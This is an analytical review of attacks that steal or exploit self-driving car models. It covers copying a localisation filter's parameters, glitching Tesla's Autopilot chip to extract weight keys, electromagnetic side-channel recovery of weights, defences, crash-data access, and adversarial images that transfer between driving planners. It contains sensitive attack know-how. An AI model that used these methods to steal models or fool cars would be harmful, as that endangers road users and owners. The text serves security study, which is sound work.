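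*Play the Imitation Game* says that the attacker needs to know nothing about the real controller. However, the lead author's master's thesis of the same name (Zhang, 2022) shows that the substitute needs sensible settings. When its starting values were far off, the average error in the recovered parameters rose from about 1% to as much as 17 times their true size. The fit also relies heavily on the controller's planned next position, in map coordinates. An attacker who reads only the steering and pedal commands would have to work out that position.

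### Centimetres on one filter, up to a metre on the other

The table shows how far the copies were from their targets. Position error is the root-mean-square difference between the two filters' estimates, and the ranges cover all the test recordings.

| Observer | Parameter error, own filter | Position error, own filter | Position error, Apollo 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps internal data | 1.3% | 0.029–0.089 m | 0.37–1.18 m |
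| Reads sensors and commands | 0.2–1.0% | 0.013–0.036 m | 0.62–1.26 m |
| Follows in another car (simulated) | 399–589% | 0.58–5.67 m | 1.26–3.07 m |

The paper's abstract says that 25 seconds of data are enough for a copy with centimetre-level accuracy. That is true only of the authors' own filter, and only for the two attackers inside the car. The 25-second figure is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that one of the recordings has 30,704 readings, and Shen and colleagues report that it lasts 289 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 readings take about nine seconds rather than 25.

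The text and the tables disagree in other places too. The text gives the follower's error on the paper's own filter as 1.26 to 3.07 metres, but those are the figures for Apollo, and the true range is wider. It gives the lowest error from tapped data as 0.042 metres, but the table has 0.029. It reports six Apollo tests with errors above a metre for the two attackers inside the car, but there are five. It also gives one of the follower's averages as 2.67 metres, but the tabulated results average 2.07. None of these mistakes changes the overall result, but the tables are the better source for the follower's error.

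For Apollo, even the best copy's position estimates differed from the original's by 0.37 metres. Shen and colleagues calculate that a sideways error of 0.295 metres is enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road. Apollo's own error on one of these recordings was 0.074 metres, so the copies lost most of the precision that makes the filter valuable.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the copy is still a useful starting point for a rival. Before any fitting, their own filter differed from Apollo's by 8.63 metres on average, while a copy fitted to sensor readings and commands differed by 0.98 metres. But a rival could tune a filter in other ways. Shen and colleagues used ordinary tuning to bring a filter of the same design within two metres of the true position, although on a different recording. *Scene-Aware Error Modeling of LiDAR/Visual Odometry for Fusion-based Vehicle Localization*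 (2020) describes how to adjust a filter's noise settings by gradients, using reliable GPS positions as the reference. A rival with a test car that records its position accurately could do this without observing anyone else's filter. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their copies with a filter tuned this way, so it is unclear how much a rival would gain by copying.

The thesis also includes a more practical test of how faithful the copies are. Shen and colleagues had shown that false GPS signals can push a car off the road if the attacker chooses two settings well, but finding those settings may take half a day of trials near the target. Zhang instead searched for the best settings on a copy, then tried them on the original. These settings worked every time on the authors' own filter but only 7% of the time on Apollo. When Shen and colleagues chose settings on Apollo itself, they succeeded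 in 98% of off-road attempts on one recording, compared with 3.7% for random false signals. The copy of Apollo was therefore little help in predicting how the original would fail.

### Following in another car

Zhang and colleagues simulated the follower by adding random errors to the recorded vehicle's own sensor readings and to the controller's output. They tried three types of noise, all of which produce only positive errors. One type raised each sensor reading by 0.1 on average and each controller output by 1. A real follower's errors would depend on distance, on traffic in between, and on what its sensors can detect. The follower can measure another car's path, but it cannot measure that car's GPS errors or access its motion sensor readings, and the filter's settings affect how the car responds to those errors.

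The effect is also small: if a filter is accurate to about five centimetres, different settings may shift the car by only a few centimetres in its lane. A follower whose own measurements are off by ten centimetres or more can hardly detect that shift, especially as wind, road camber and the steering system also move the car. *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2022) finds a related theoretical limit: when some of a system's inputs are unknown, one standard method cannot determine *Q* and *R* together, because more than one pair fits the data.

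Zhang and colleagues call the follower's errors comparable to those of academic filters, which are also wrong by a metre or more. Matching those filters is a low standard for a car that has to stay in its lane. The attacker's parameter estimates were wrong by four to six times the true values on average, so the attack did not recover the secret parameters.

### Different parameters, identical behaviour

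Even an attacker with perfect data may be unable to tell which parameters the target uses. After many cycles, the gain of the one-number filter settles at a steady value. The uncertainty then grows by *Q* in each prediction and shrinks by the same amount in each correction, so *K* × *P*⁻ = *Q*. Combining this with the formula for the gain gives:

(*P*⁻)² − *Q* × *P*⁻ − *Q* × *R* = 0

- If *Q* and *R* are both 1, *P*⁻ is 1.618 and the gain is 1.618 / 2.618, or 0.618.
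- If *Q* and *R* are both 4, *P*⁻ is 6.472 and the gain is 6.472 / 10.472, which is also 0.618.

From then on, the two filters make the same estimate from every measurement. Only the ratio of *Q* to *R* affects the steady gain, so an observer can recover that ratio from the estimates but not the two values. Multiplying all the full filter's noise matrices and its starting uncertainty by the same number also leaves its estimates unchanged. ReLU networks have a similar ambiguity.

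Engineers have known this for decades from system identification, the practice of working out a system's equations from its recorded inputs and outputs. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015), which Zhang and colleagues cite, warns that a filter can have the correct gain even when *Q* and *R* are far from their true values. *Identification of a Kalman filter* (2026) avoids the problem by estimating the gain directly.

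Even when *R* is known, *Q* cannot always be recovered. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) proves that different choices of *Q* can give identical gains and estimates when an object moves at roughly constant velocity and only its position is measured. *Identifiability Analysis of Noise Covariances for LTI Stochastic Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2022) gives conditions under which only one *Q* fits, and suggests adding assumptions when those conditions do not hold. TaskMaster's cut to four values is one such assumption. It can remove some of the ambiguity if the target's *Q* has that form, but it leaves the overall scale undetermined.

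The starting values may partly explain how Zhang and colleagues got within 1% of their own filter's parameters. According to the main text, the search began from random values, but according to an appendix, it began from values based on Solà's work, which was also the source of the target filter. If the appendix is right, the search started close to the true parameters. When Zhang and colleagues started *R* from a range well above its true values, the parameter error for the attacker with tapped data rose from 1.3% to 92%. On Apollo, where the attacker saw sensor readings and commands, the same change raised the position error from 0.85 to 5.64 metres.

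Some details of a real filter can reveal the scale of *Q* and *R*. If the attacker knows the starting uncertainty, the first few gains can help. With *P* = 1 at the start, the first gain is 0.667 when *Q* and *R* are both 1, and 0.556 when they are both 4. TaskMaster discards this warm-up period because the estimates are unreliable. Many filters also reject a measurement if the square of its distance from the prediction, divided by *P*⁻ + *R*, exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841. For a GPS reading four metres from the prediction, this value is 6.1 in the filter with *Q* and *R* of 1, which rejects the reading, and 1.5 in the filter with *Q* and *R* of 4, which uses it. An attacker who recorded enough bad readings could tell the two filters apart.

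"Stealing parameters" can therefore mean copying the filter's gains or recovering the actual *Q* and *R*. A rival who wants a filter that tracks a car in the same way needs only the right gains, and any *Q* and *R* that produce them will do. But the two filters in the example differ in how uncertain their estimates are calculated to be. After each correction, the standard deviation is 0.79 metres for the first and 1.57 metres for the second. If the car uses that figure to decide when to slow down or stop relying on a sensor, a copy with the wrong scale will lead to those decisions at the wrong times, even though its position estimates match.

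### Why there are often no queries to audit

A cloud service receives every query from a customer's account, so its owner can look for unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that this check fails for a car because their attackers never have to send queries. The filter processes inputs from the road as it would on any other drive while the attacker only records, and an attacker who follows the car doesn't touch it. The car's logs would therefore look the same whether or not someone was recording.

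The exception is an attacker who feeds artificial data into a car's computer on a workbench. Those inputs might look strange, but the company would find out only if the computer detected and reported them, and the attacker can block the report by disconnecting the computer from the network.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two partial remedies against attackers with access to the car. The company could encrypt all messages between the car's computers, or install a module that erases the filter's parameters when someone tries to break into the hardware. Encryption would make tapping harder, but an attacker could still bring sensors and film the steering wheel. A clumsy repair might trigger the erasure and leave the car unable to locate itself. Neither remedy affects an attacker who follows the car, who is limited mainly by how poorly it can be observed from outside.

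### From filters to learned driving stacks

TaskMaster had only 13 numbers to find because it relies on already knowing the target's equations. In the thesis, Zhang tried to imitate the filter without using the known formulas. He trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, but they failed to reproduce it. Zhang attributes this to the number of parameters to train, the shortage of GPS and lidar readings, and the networks' lack of direct access to the previous estimate. This was one attempt on a single graphics card, and a company with recordings from a whole fleet might succeed. But the failure suggests that a few seconds of driving are enough only when the attacker already knows nearly everything about the model.

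Even localisation filters may no longer have a short list of constants to steal. In the scene-aware filter from 2020, a trained model predicts the noise matrix from the car's surroundings at each moment, so a thief would have to copy that model as well. The Apollo result also comes from version 2.5, which Zhang and colleagues tested when version 6.0 was already out, though they expected the filter to have changed little.

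The method is still relevant to any hand-tuned filter or controller that a company runs alongside its neural networks, if an attacker can read its inputs and outputs. It does not work on the networks themselves, because no textbook formula reduces their billions of parameters to 13.

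## Can the weights be taken from the car's own computer?

Published research has come close but has not produced a working model. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin reported that they could extract the key that encrypts the weights in Tesla's Autopilot computer, though nobody appears to have published usable weights from it. Another team measured electromagnetic signals from small Nvidia boards and recovered up to 9,564 parameters, whereas a driving network has millions or billions.

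### What changes when the attacker has the car

A driving model runs inside the car, so the car's buyer has the encrypted weights file, the computer that decrypts it, and whatever keys that computer needs. Users of a cloud service receive only the model's answers.

An attacker who has the car can also work on it in a garage for months, disconnected from the network, and buy a second computer from a wrecked car to practise on. Extracting the weights from one car may be enough to get those of a whole fleet, since cars that run the same software version presumably carry the same weights.

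A car's computer has to decrypt the weights before using them, so they must exist in plain form somewhere while the car is driving. Phones have the same problem. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews the theft of models from phones and similar devices. In one study it cites, researchers unpacked 16,500 Android apps and extracted 211 models, of which only 19% were encrypted. Another team recovered models from a phone's memory even when the developers had applied three layers of encryption, because the app had to decrypt the models to use them.

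### How Tesla guards its weights

*Glitching AP4*, a slide deck by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes how Tesla handles this in Hardware 4, the Autopilot computer it introduced in 2023. The slides are undated but come from RuhrSec, a security conference in Bochum, probably the 2025 edition, which was held on 20 and 21 February (Horst Görtz Institute, *RuhrSec 2025 offers knowledge transfer and networking*).

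1. The car's computer downloads the weights from Tesla in encrypted form.
2. Tesla sends the weight encryption key separately, encrypted for that one computer and signed to prove where it came from.
3. A small co-processor, separate from the processors that run the Autopilot software, checks the signature and decrypts the key. It then encrypts the key again, using another key that belongs to the chip, and stores the result.
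4. When the car needs the model, the co-processor arranges for the weights to go into protected memory in the neural-network accelerator, where the hardware decrypts them. In Tesla's design, the plain weights never leave that memory.

The main Autopilot software handles the weights only in encrypted form, which avoids the weakness of the phone apps. Tesla's older computers had less protection because, unlike newer units, they did not encrypt their storage. The weights themselves may still have been encrypted, so unencrypted storage alone does not show that anyone could read them.

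### Which keys leaked

The TU Berlin team briefly disturbed the power supply of the chip's security processor, which made it accept software it should have rejected. They then worked out which secrets an attacker could reach.

| Key | Purpose | Researchers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Extractable |
| Storage key | Encrypts the computer's storage | Possibly extractable (marked with a question mark) |
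| Weight encryption key | Encrypts the downloaded weights | Extractable |
| Chip's root key and the keys built on it | Protect other keys, including the stored weight key | "Seem to be safe" |

When the computer uses the weight key, the key passes unencrypted through the co-processor's memory, so someone who controls the co-processor can read it. The chip's own keys instead stay in hardware slots, where the encryption circuits can use them but software cannot read them. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using such slots whenever possible.

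Their results also show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. On the one chip they measured, only 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. Those odds would be a fair defence against someone with only one try, but their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so one succeeded roughly every six seconds.

Much the same attack had worked on the previous computer, Hardware 3, and the team found no new measures against it in Hardware 4. Electrek had reported that a well-known Tesla hacker, "greentheonly", saw some security improvements in Hardware 4, but they did not stop this attack.

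In principle, someone with the weight key and the encrypted file could decrypt the weights without reaching the protected memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues therefore warn that the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights". However, they do not show any decrypted weights or a copy that they ran or tested, and it appears that no later publication does either.

After decrypting the file, a thief would still have to figure out how to use the model. Nayan and colleagues point out that an extracted model may be useless to someone who doesn't understand its format, inputs or outputs, and that uncommon software makes these harder to work out. Tesla designs its own accelerator, so its model files are probably suited only to that chip. The thief would also need to know how the Autopilot software prepares camera images and interprets the network's output. This is less of an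 obstacle because the TU Berlin team could extract that software too, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), an announcement of the team's earlier talk.

### Reading weights from electromagnetic signals

An attacker who cannot get the keys may still be able to measure the chip while it works with the unencrypted weights. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *BarraCUDA*, tried this on the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small Nvidia computers for products such as cameras and robots. They assume that the software has no exploitable flaws, and that the attacker can open the device, knows the network's architecture and has an identical board to practise on.

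The attack relies on how the chip calculates a layer's output. The chip multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results to a running total, one or a few at a time. Each change to the total flips some of the bits that store it, which slightly alters the electromagnetic signal.

Suppose the total is 4 (0100 in binary) and the next input is 3. A weight of 1 would raise the total to 7 (0111) and flip two bits, while a weight of 2 would raise it to 10 (1010) and flip three. A single measurement is too noisy to distinguish the two weights, and many other weights would flip the same number of bits. But over very many measurements with different inputs, the correct weight predicts the signal better than any other.

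| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Measurements needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time to collect and align them | 11–12 days | 2 days |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Horvath and colleagues targeted EfficientNet-B0, a public image classifier design with millions of parameters. They filled it with random weights, so they were not trying to recover anything a company had trained.

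At six minutes per weight, one machine would take more than 11 years to extract a million weights. The work is easy to split, so a thousand machines could finish it in about four days. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. A thousand machines would need more than 300 years to extract the 32 billion parameters in the vision-language part of Alpamayo 2 Super.

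Deeper layers can also be harder to attack. With 8-bit weights, each addition in those layers usually combines four weights, so the attacker has to consider about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values for a single weight. Inputs that cancel three of the four weights would avoid this problem, but Horvath and colleagues did not show that an attacker can produce such inputs deep inside a network.

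Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised its customers to prevent physical access. Carmakers cannot do this because buyers have physical access to their own cars, though it may be practical for a camera in a locked factory.

### From laboratory boards to cars

*SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024), by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, reviews the research on this type of attack. Horváth also led the BarraCUDA work. In most of the studies reviewed, researchers recovered a single block of nine weights, usually in a network's first layer, and assumed the method would extend to the rest.

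One reason to doubt this, according to the review, is that errors accumulate from layer to layer. To attack the second layer, an attacker needs its inputs, which they calculate from the weights recovered from the first. Horváth and colleagues simulated the effect by adding random errors to trained image classifiers. For MobileNet, a compact network, the recovered weights needed a correlation of 99.94% with the originals to keep the classifier's accuracy above 77.8%. The best attacks at the time reached a correlation of 99.75%.

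But another network in the same test, DenseNet-121, needed only about 99.7%, which those attacks could already achieve. The comparison is also rough, because the review treats the correlation between two sets of weights as if it were the accuracy of an attack. The simulation shows that small errors can ruin a copy, but the limit differs between networks.

Even a flawed copy may be useful. According to the review, errors in the weights may matter little to someone who only wants to find images that fool the original model. A rival could perhaps also repair the copy with further training, which would cost less than training a model from scratch.

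Nayan and colleagues tried to reproduce published attacks and defences for models on devices. Many of the projects had no public code or would not run, and some did worse on real-world models than originally reported. None of the physical side-channel studies in the 2024 review had recovered weights from transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

For a production car, stealing a decryption key looks like a more serious threat than measuring the weights. The key is short, and it decrypts every weight without error, however large the model is.

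### What the defences cost and where they fail

Secure boot is the basis for most of the other defences. When the computer starts, each piece of software checks the maker's signature on the next before running it, beginning with code built permanently into the chip. This adds little overhead once the car is on the road, but a fault in the permanent code can undermine everything that follows, and no update can correct it. Katze's talk *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* presented such a fault in December 2025. It affects every Nvidia Tegra X2, a chip that Tesla used in its Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers, and the Chaos Computer Club's notice for the talk confirms that the attack works on Tesla's hardware. Those computers date from 2016 and 2017, so some of the cars with them will probably be on the road for years.

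Chips can also monitor for tampering. TROOPERS's talk announcement *Happy Little Accidents* describes a Mercedes-Benz immobiliser, the part that stops a car from starting without the right key. The immobiliser monitors its own voltage and clock and permanently seals some of its settings, and researchers who attacked it made only partial progress. But an immobiliser is much simpler than a driving computer, and an overly sensitive monitor could shut down the computer while it is steering the car.

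Only the hardware-held keys in Tesla's design seemed to survive the TU Berlin attack. Such keys require dedicated circuits and protect only what passes through those circuits. If software handles even one important key unencrypted, as happened with the weight key, an attacker can target that key instead.

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the rest of the system cannot read. Running the whole model inside one would protect its weights, but Nayan and colleagues found that these environments are usually too small for large models and slow them down considerably. Some designs put only the most sensitive layers inside, but the data passing in and out can reveal information about the model. Extending the protection to a graphics processor may require new hardware. At one byte per parameter, the vision-language part of Alpamayo 2 Super would fill 32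 gigabytes, so a maker would have to protect most of the computer's memory.

Tesla isolates the weights in the accelerator's own memory, which lets the model run at full speed. This keeps the weights away from the main software but not from an attacker who has the key. Isolation also doesn't reduce electromagnetic signals, but engineers can do so by adding shielding, shuffling the order of calculations or mixing random numbers into them. Shuffling and mixing make the chip slower or larger, according to the 2024 review by Horváth and colleagues, and a driving computer has little time to spare.

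Another possible defence is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so the car would never have to decrypt the weights. Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for practical use. They conclude that no single type of defence is enough, because an attacker blocked by one can try another route.

### Who else the locks keep out

The security that keeps rivals from copying the weights also blocks people who want to inspect the computer for other reasons. The Chaos Computer Club pointed out in its announcement of the TU Berlin team's 2023 talk that Tesla's security prevents outsiders from reading camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash. Kühnapfel and colleagues add that access like theirs would let independent researchers look for privacy violations and safety flaws. They warn that "the window for 3rd party analysis is closing"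 as the hardware becomes harder to open.

Crash investigators had already faced this problem by 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was relying on Uber for data about one of the company's self-driving cars, which had killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The board wanted standards that would make data from automated systems "readily available". The road safety regulator replied that it was working on this with industry groups and that voluntary guidance would apply in the meantime.

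In April 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot switched on hit a parked car in Florida, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla said it did not have important data about the crash. For their lawsuit, the victims' lawyers turned to the hacker greentheonly, and after long negotiations Tesla agreed to terms under which he could examine the data from the Autopilot computer, the Washington Post reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. According to the Post's account, quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), he found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents, where the system had marked it for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received it.

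Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, according to the Post, as quoted in Pixel Envy. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied that Tesla had hidden anything on purpose, ITC.ua reports. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The verdict was under appeal in July 2026, according to 快科技's Chinese-language report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

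This dispute was about records of a single crash, not the weights, but the records were stored in the same computer as the weights, and greentheonly could read them from a copy. If the computer had encrypted its storage, the copy would have been unreadable without the key, and the victims' lawyers would have depended on Tesla or on someone who could break in.

Owners can also lose out when a manufacturer ends support. Katze started her research because Magic Leap, which makes augmented-reality headsets, had switched off the servers needed to activate them, leaving working devices almost useless. Car owners could be in a similar position if a carmaker stopped supporting an old driving computer. The law may or may not allow them to open the computer themselves.

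### The makers' case for keeping the locks

If a car's owner can install altered software on its driving computer, so can a thief or a careless tuner, and that software could endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Elon Musk has called the hacking of self-driving cars a top concern at Tesla, according to Electrek. Access to the weights would also help attackers design images that fool the network, though Kühnapfel and colleagues present the study of such flaws as a benefit of independent access.

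Encrypted storage also protects the car's user. The 2023 attack could extract a user's data along with Tesla's code, so someone who steals or buys a used Autopilot computer may obtain the previous owner's recordings. The weights may also contain information about people in the training data.

Carmakers also want to protect their investment in training the model and the income from features that customers pay to unlock. When some of the same researchers broke into Tesla's entertainment computer, they listed activating locked features among their reasons (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*).

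None of this requires that only the maker can read crash data, and makers can benefit when investigators get it. In July 2026, the NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla that hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Such a finding is more convincing when the maker did not select the evidence.

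Tesla's computer already encrypts its storage and its weights with different keys, so Tesla could in principle let an investigator read the recordings from a crashed car while the weights stayed encrypted. Finding out why the network misjudged a scene would also require running the model. Tesla could do this on scenes the investigator chose, if the investigator could verify that it was the same model that had been in the car.

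## What is a stolen driving model worth?

A copied driving model can save a rival much of the cost of labelling data, as well as some tuning and training. The rival still lacks the driving records, test results and know-how that the owner uses to adapt and improve the original. A copy may also help an attacker fool other people's cars, though nobody has measured how much a copy of a commercial car's network would help. By 2026, rivals and attackers could download capable driving models for free, which makes stealing one less attractive.

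### What a copy leaves undone

Stealing a driving model can save considerable time and money. Baidu's specialists needed more than six months to tune Apollo's localisation filter, and the attackers who copied object detectors paid nobody to label their images. But a thief would still have to do most of the work of putting a model on the road.

A thief who copies all of a driving model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads Alpamayo 1, the first of NVIDIA's open driving models. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA released the weights and the code to run them, but not the 80,000 hours of selected driving data or the training recipe. Without these, other researchers find it harder to correct the model's weaknesses.

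The recipe matters because driving networks easily learn bad shortcuts. In most recordings, a car's current speed is a good predictor of its speed a few seconds later. A network can therefore score well by maintaining the car's speed, but brake too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI's engineers reduced this problem by withholding the speed reading until the network had learned to interpret the camera images. A thief who retrained a stolen model without knowing such tricks could bring the problem back.

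A copy also stops improving. Lekkala and colleagues describe a cycle in which more users produce more data, which helps a company build better models and attract more users. A thief gets only the model this cycle has produced by the time of the theft. Someone who copied version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in 2024 would have been three major versions behind by July 2026.

A stolen model must also work with the new car's cameras and computer. A network trained with one set of cameras may misjudge distances when the cameras are higher, further apart or have different lenses. It also has to run fast enough on the new computer. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), moving a large model into a vehicle means shrinking it, preserving its reasoning and testing it on the target hardware. On the company's car computer, NVIDIA's small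 model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion parameters, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels up to 3.8 metres in that time. A rival that adapted a stolen model to a slower chip would have to test again how the model drives.

A company also uses those tests as evidence. To get approval for an automated car, it generally has to explain how it designed and tested the system, and it may have to do so again in court after a crash. The owner's test records apply to the owner's car, not the thief's, and a thief who cited them would reveal the theft.

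### Does copying cost less than labelling?

Researchers often assume that copying a model is cheaper than building one. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, tested this assumption. They count copying as worthwhile if:

*n* × (*p* + *c*) > *n*ₐ × (*p*ₐ + *c*ₐ)

The left side is the owner's cost for *n* training examples, each of which costs *p* to label and *c* to collect. The right side is the attacker's cost for *n*ₐ queries, each of which costs *p*ₐ for the answer and *c*ₐ to obtain the input. The formula omits computing costs.

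The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories, and MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the basic attack, the attacker has a random share of the target model's training examples, sends them to the target and trains a copy on its answers.

| Share of training data the attacker has | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy, MNLI |
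|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Target model, for comparison | 95.5% | 83.6% |

Other attackers added unrelated photographs, random noise or generated pictures to their queries. These helped most when the attacker had little suitable data. With 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the extra queries improved the copy's performance by up to 50%, but with half the images they improved it by at most 1.4%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to in-distribution data (the kind the target was trained on and is used for) matters more than how the attacker chooses queries.

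Unrelated queries help only if a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs reveals something about its behaviour on familiar ones. If a model separates two categories with a single straight line, a query anywhere near that line helps to locate it. If the boundary instead bends in several places outside the familiar region, an attacker who doesn't know where that region lies has to map every bend, though most are useless for the task. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the target's answers to unfamiliar inputs with plausible but wrong ones. The unrelated queries then helped much less, and some copies did no better than those trained without them.

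The target's answers were also no better for training a copy than ordinary labels. When the attacker had enough suitable data, copies reached nearly the same accuracy whether they were trained on the target's full probabilities, its labels alone, or the original dataset's correct labels. In one comparison, they learned at about the same speed. Such an attacker saves money by querying the target only if its answers cost less than labels from another source.

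Shafran and colleagues calculate that labelling all of CIFAR-10 would cost $2,400 at the $0.04 per label that Amazon charged. An attack with 20 million generated images saves money only if each answer costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 well-chosen images, 5% of the dataset, could pay up to $0.80 per answer.

The 20 million queries would have cost $10,000 at the lowest price on Google's prediction service in 2016. A company could afford that, but it is more than four times the cost of the labels.

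The $0.80 figure overstates what an attacker should pay per answer. It compares the price of 3,000 answers with the cost of labelling all 60,000 images, although even a copy trained on 10% of the training data was much less accurate than the target. Someone who already has the 3,000 images could have people label them for $120. Since correct labels work as well as the target's answers, querying the target saves money only if each answer costs less than $0.04.

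It is less certain how far these results apply to driving, because thumbnails and sentence pairs are simpler than traffic, and an outsider would seldom have the target's own training data. The choice of queries may also matter more for detectors, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### The same calculation for road footage

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, trained their models on 33,805 frames from a camera in a car. The estimate below is what a company would pay to label these frames for an object detector. It assumes ten objects per frame and $0.04 per box, the price Amazon charged to label a whole image. Like the original calculation, it assumes the images are free.

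| | CIFAR-10 | Road frames (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Images the owner labels | 60,000 | 33,805 |
| Cost per image | $0.04 | $0.40 |
| Total labelling cost | $2,400 | $13,522 |
| Highest worthwhile price per answer, 20 million generated queries | $0.00012 | $0.00068 |
| Highest worthwhile price per answer, 5% of the images | $0.80 | $8.00 |
| Cost of having people label that 5% | $120 | $676 |

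Drawing a box takes longer than choosing a category. If each box cost five times as much, every dollar figure in the right-hand column would be multiplied by five, and labelling all the frames would cost about $68,000. That is still a small sum for a carmaker, and probably less than paying an engineer to carry out the theft.

KE:SAI trained its model on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. Sampling that much data at one frame per second would give 6.5 million frames, which would cost $2.6 million to label at $0.40 each and $13 million at $2 each. A company might well be tempted to steal a model to avoid that cost.

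An attacker with the car's computer on a workbench pays no fee per query. At ten queries a second, 20 million queries would take 23 days, and the main costs would be the computer and the work of connecting to it. But 20 million is the number used for thumbnails, and generated pictures the size of a camera frame would probably require many more queries.

Some driving models don't need this labelling. Deng and colleagues trained their models to predict steering angles that the car had recorded while a person drove. The owner gets labels like these at no extra cost, and a rival with its own cars can too.

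### A rival with footage but no labels

The argument that copying needs in-distribution data is less reassuring in the car industry than elsewhere, because a rival carmaker may already have such data. Its customers' cars film roads every day, but it may lack good labels for the video. Shafran and colleagues accept that copying can be worthwhile where labels are expensive, such as for medical data. A carmaker with unlabelled video is in a similar position to a hospital with unlabelled scans.

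Besides drawing bounding boxes around objects, a good target model could predict which pedestrian is about to cross or show how to pass a badly parked van. Human drivers provide examples of such manoeuvres, but not always good ones, and a fleet may record very few examples of a rare situation. A robotaxi company's model might provide consistent answers where hiring experts to supply them would be slow and expensive.

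This reply supports a narrower threat than people usually imagine, because copying would help an established carmaker with plenty of footage much more than a start-up with none. The carmaker would also have to run its footage through the target model, which means getting inside a car's computer, since driving models mostly aren't available as cloud services. Its cameras would differ from the ones the target model was built for, so some of the labels would be poor. A company of that size can usually afford to pay for labels instead.

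It can also get labels from an open model. Alpamayo 2 Super can produce training annotations as well as paths and explanations, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, a Chinese news item from August 2026. Its licence allows carmakers to build and sell products based on it. Stealing a closed model is therefore useful mainly for the labels that it gets right and open models get wrong. Those are probably the rare and difficult cases, and no published study has measured how many there are.

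### Practising attacks on a copy

Some attackers have no interest in building a car. They want to make someone else's car misread a scene, and a copy gives them somewhere to practise. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a model err. One simple way to create it is:

*x′* = *x* + ε × sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the image and ∇*L* is the gradient of the model's loss. The attack changes every pixel's value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. If ε is 0.05 and brightening a pixel increases the loss, a brightness of 0.40 becomes 0.45. An attacker can calculate these directions exactly for a copy but not for a black-box target. The copy therefore helps if changes prepared on it also fool the original, which researchers call transfer.

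Lekkala and colleagues tested it on a pedestrian detector. Their copy scored 85.7% on a measure of box overlap, compared with 96.1% for the original. Fooling the original took 7% noise when the noise was calculated on the copy and 5% when it was calculated on the original, so the copy was nearly as useful as the real weights. But the report is brief and covers only one detector, the noise was added to digital images, and the team was developing a commercial product against model theft.

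Other studies used separately trained networks as stand-ins instead of copies. Deng and colleagues trained three steering networks of different designs on the same recordings, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the steering output by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. With full access to the network, four of their five methods succeeded 98% of the time on average. When they prepared the attacks on one network and tried them on another, the average fell to 4%, although one combination reached 30%.

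Deng and colleagues conclude that companies should keep the details of their driving models secret. Their results suggest that the original weights are very valuable to an attacker and that another network trained for the same job is worth little. A copy trained on the target's outputs should fall somewhere in between, but they did not test one.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer driving models. In *Off the Rails*, they attacked four open planners that choose a path by scoring a fixed list of candidates. They used the planners' weights to alter pixel values by at most 3%, which changed the chosen path in every test and raised collision rates to between 26% and 51%. Each altered image took one or two seconds to make on a single consumer graphics card. Attacks prepared on one family of planners had almost no effect on another, but some worked on other planners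 in the same family. The collision rates may not apply to cars that have a separate safety check on the final path, such as Waymo's, because none of the tested planners had one.

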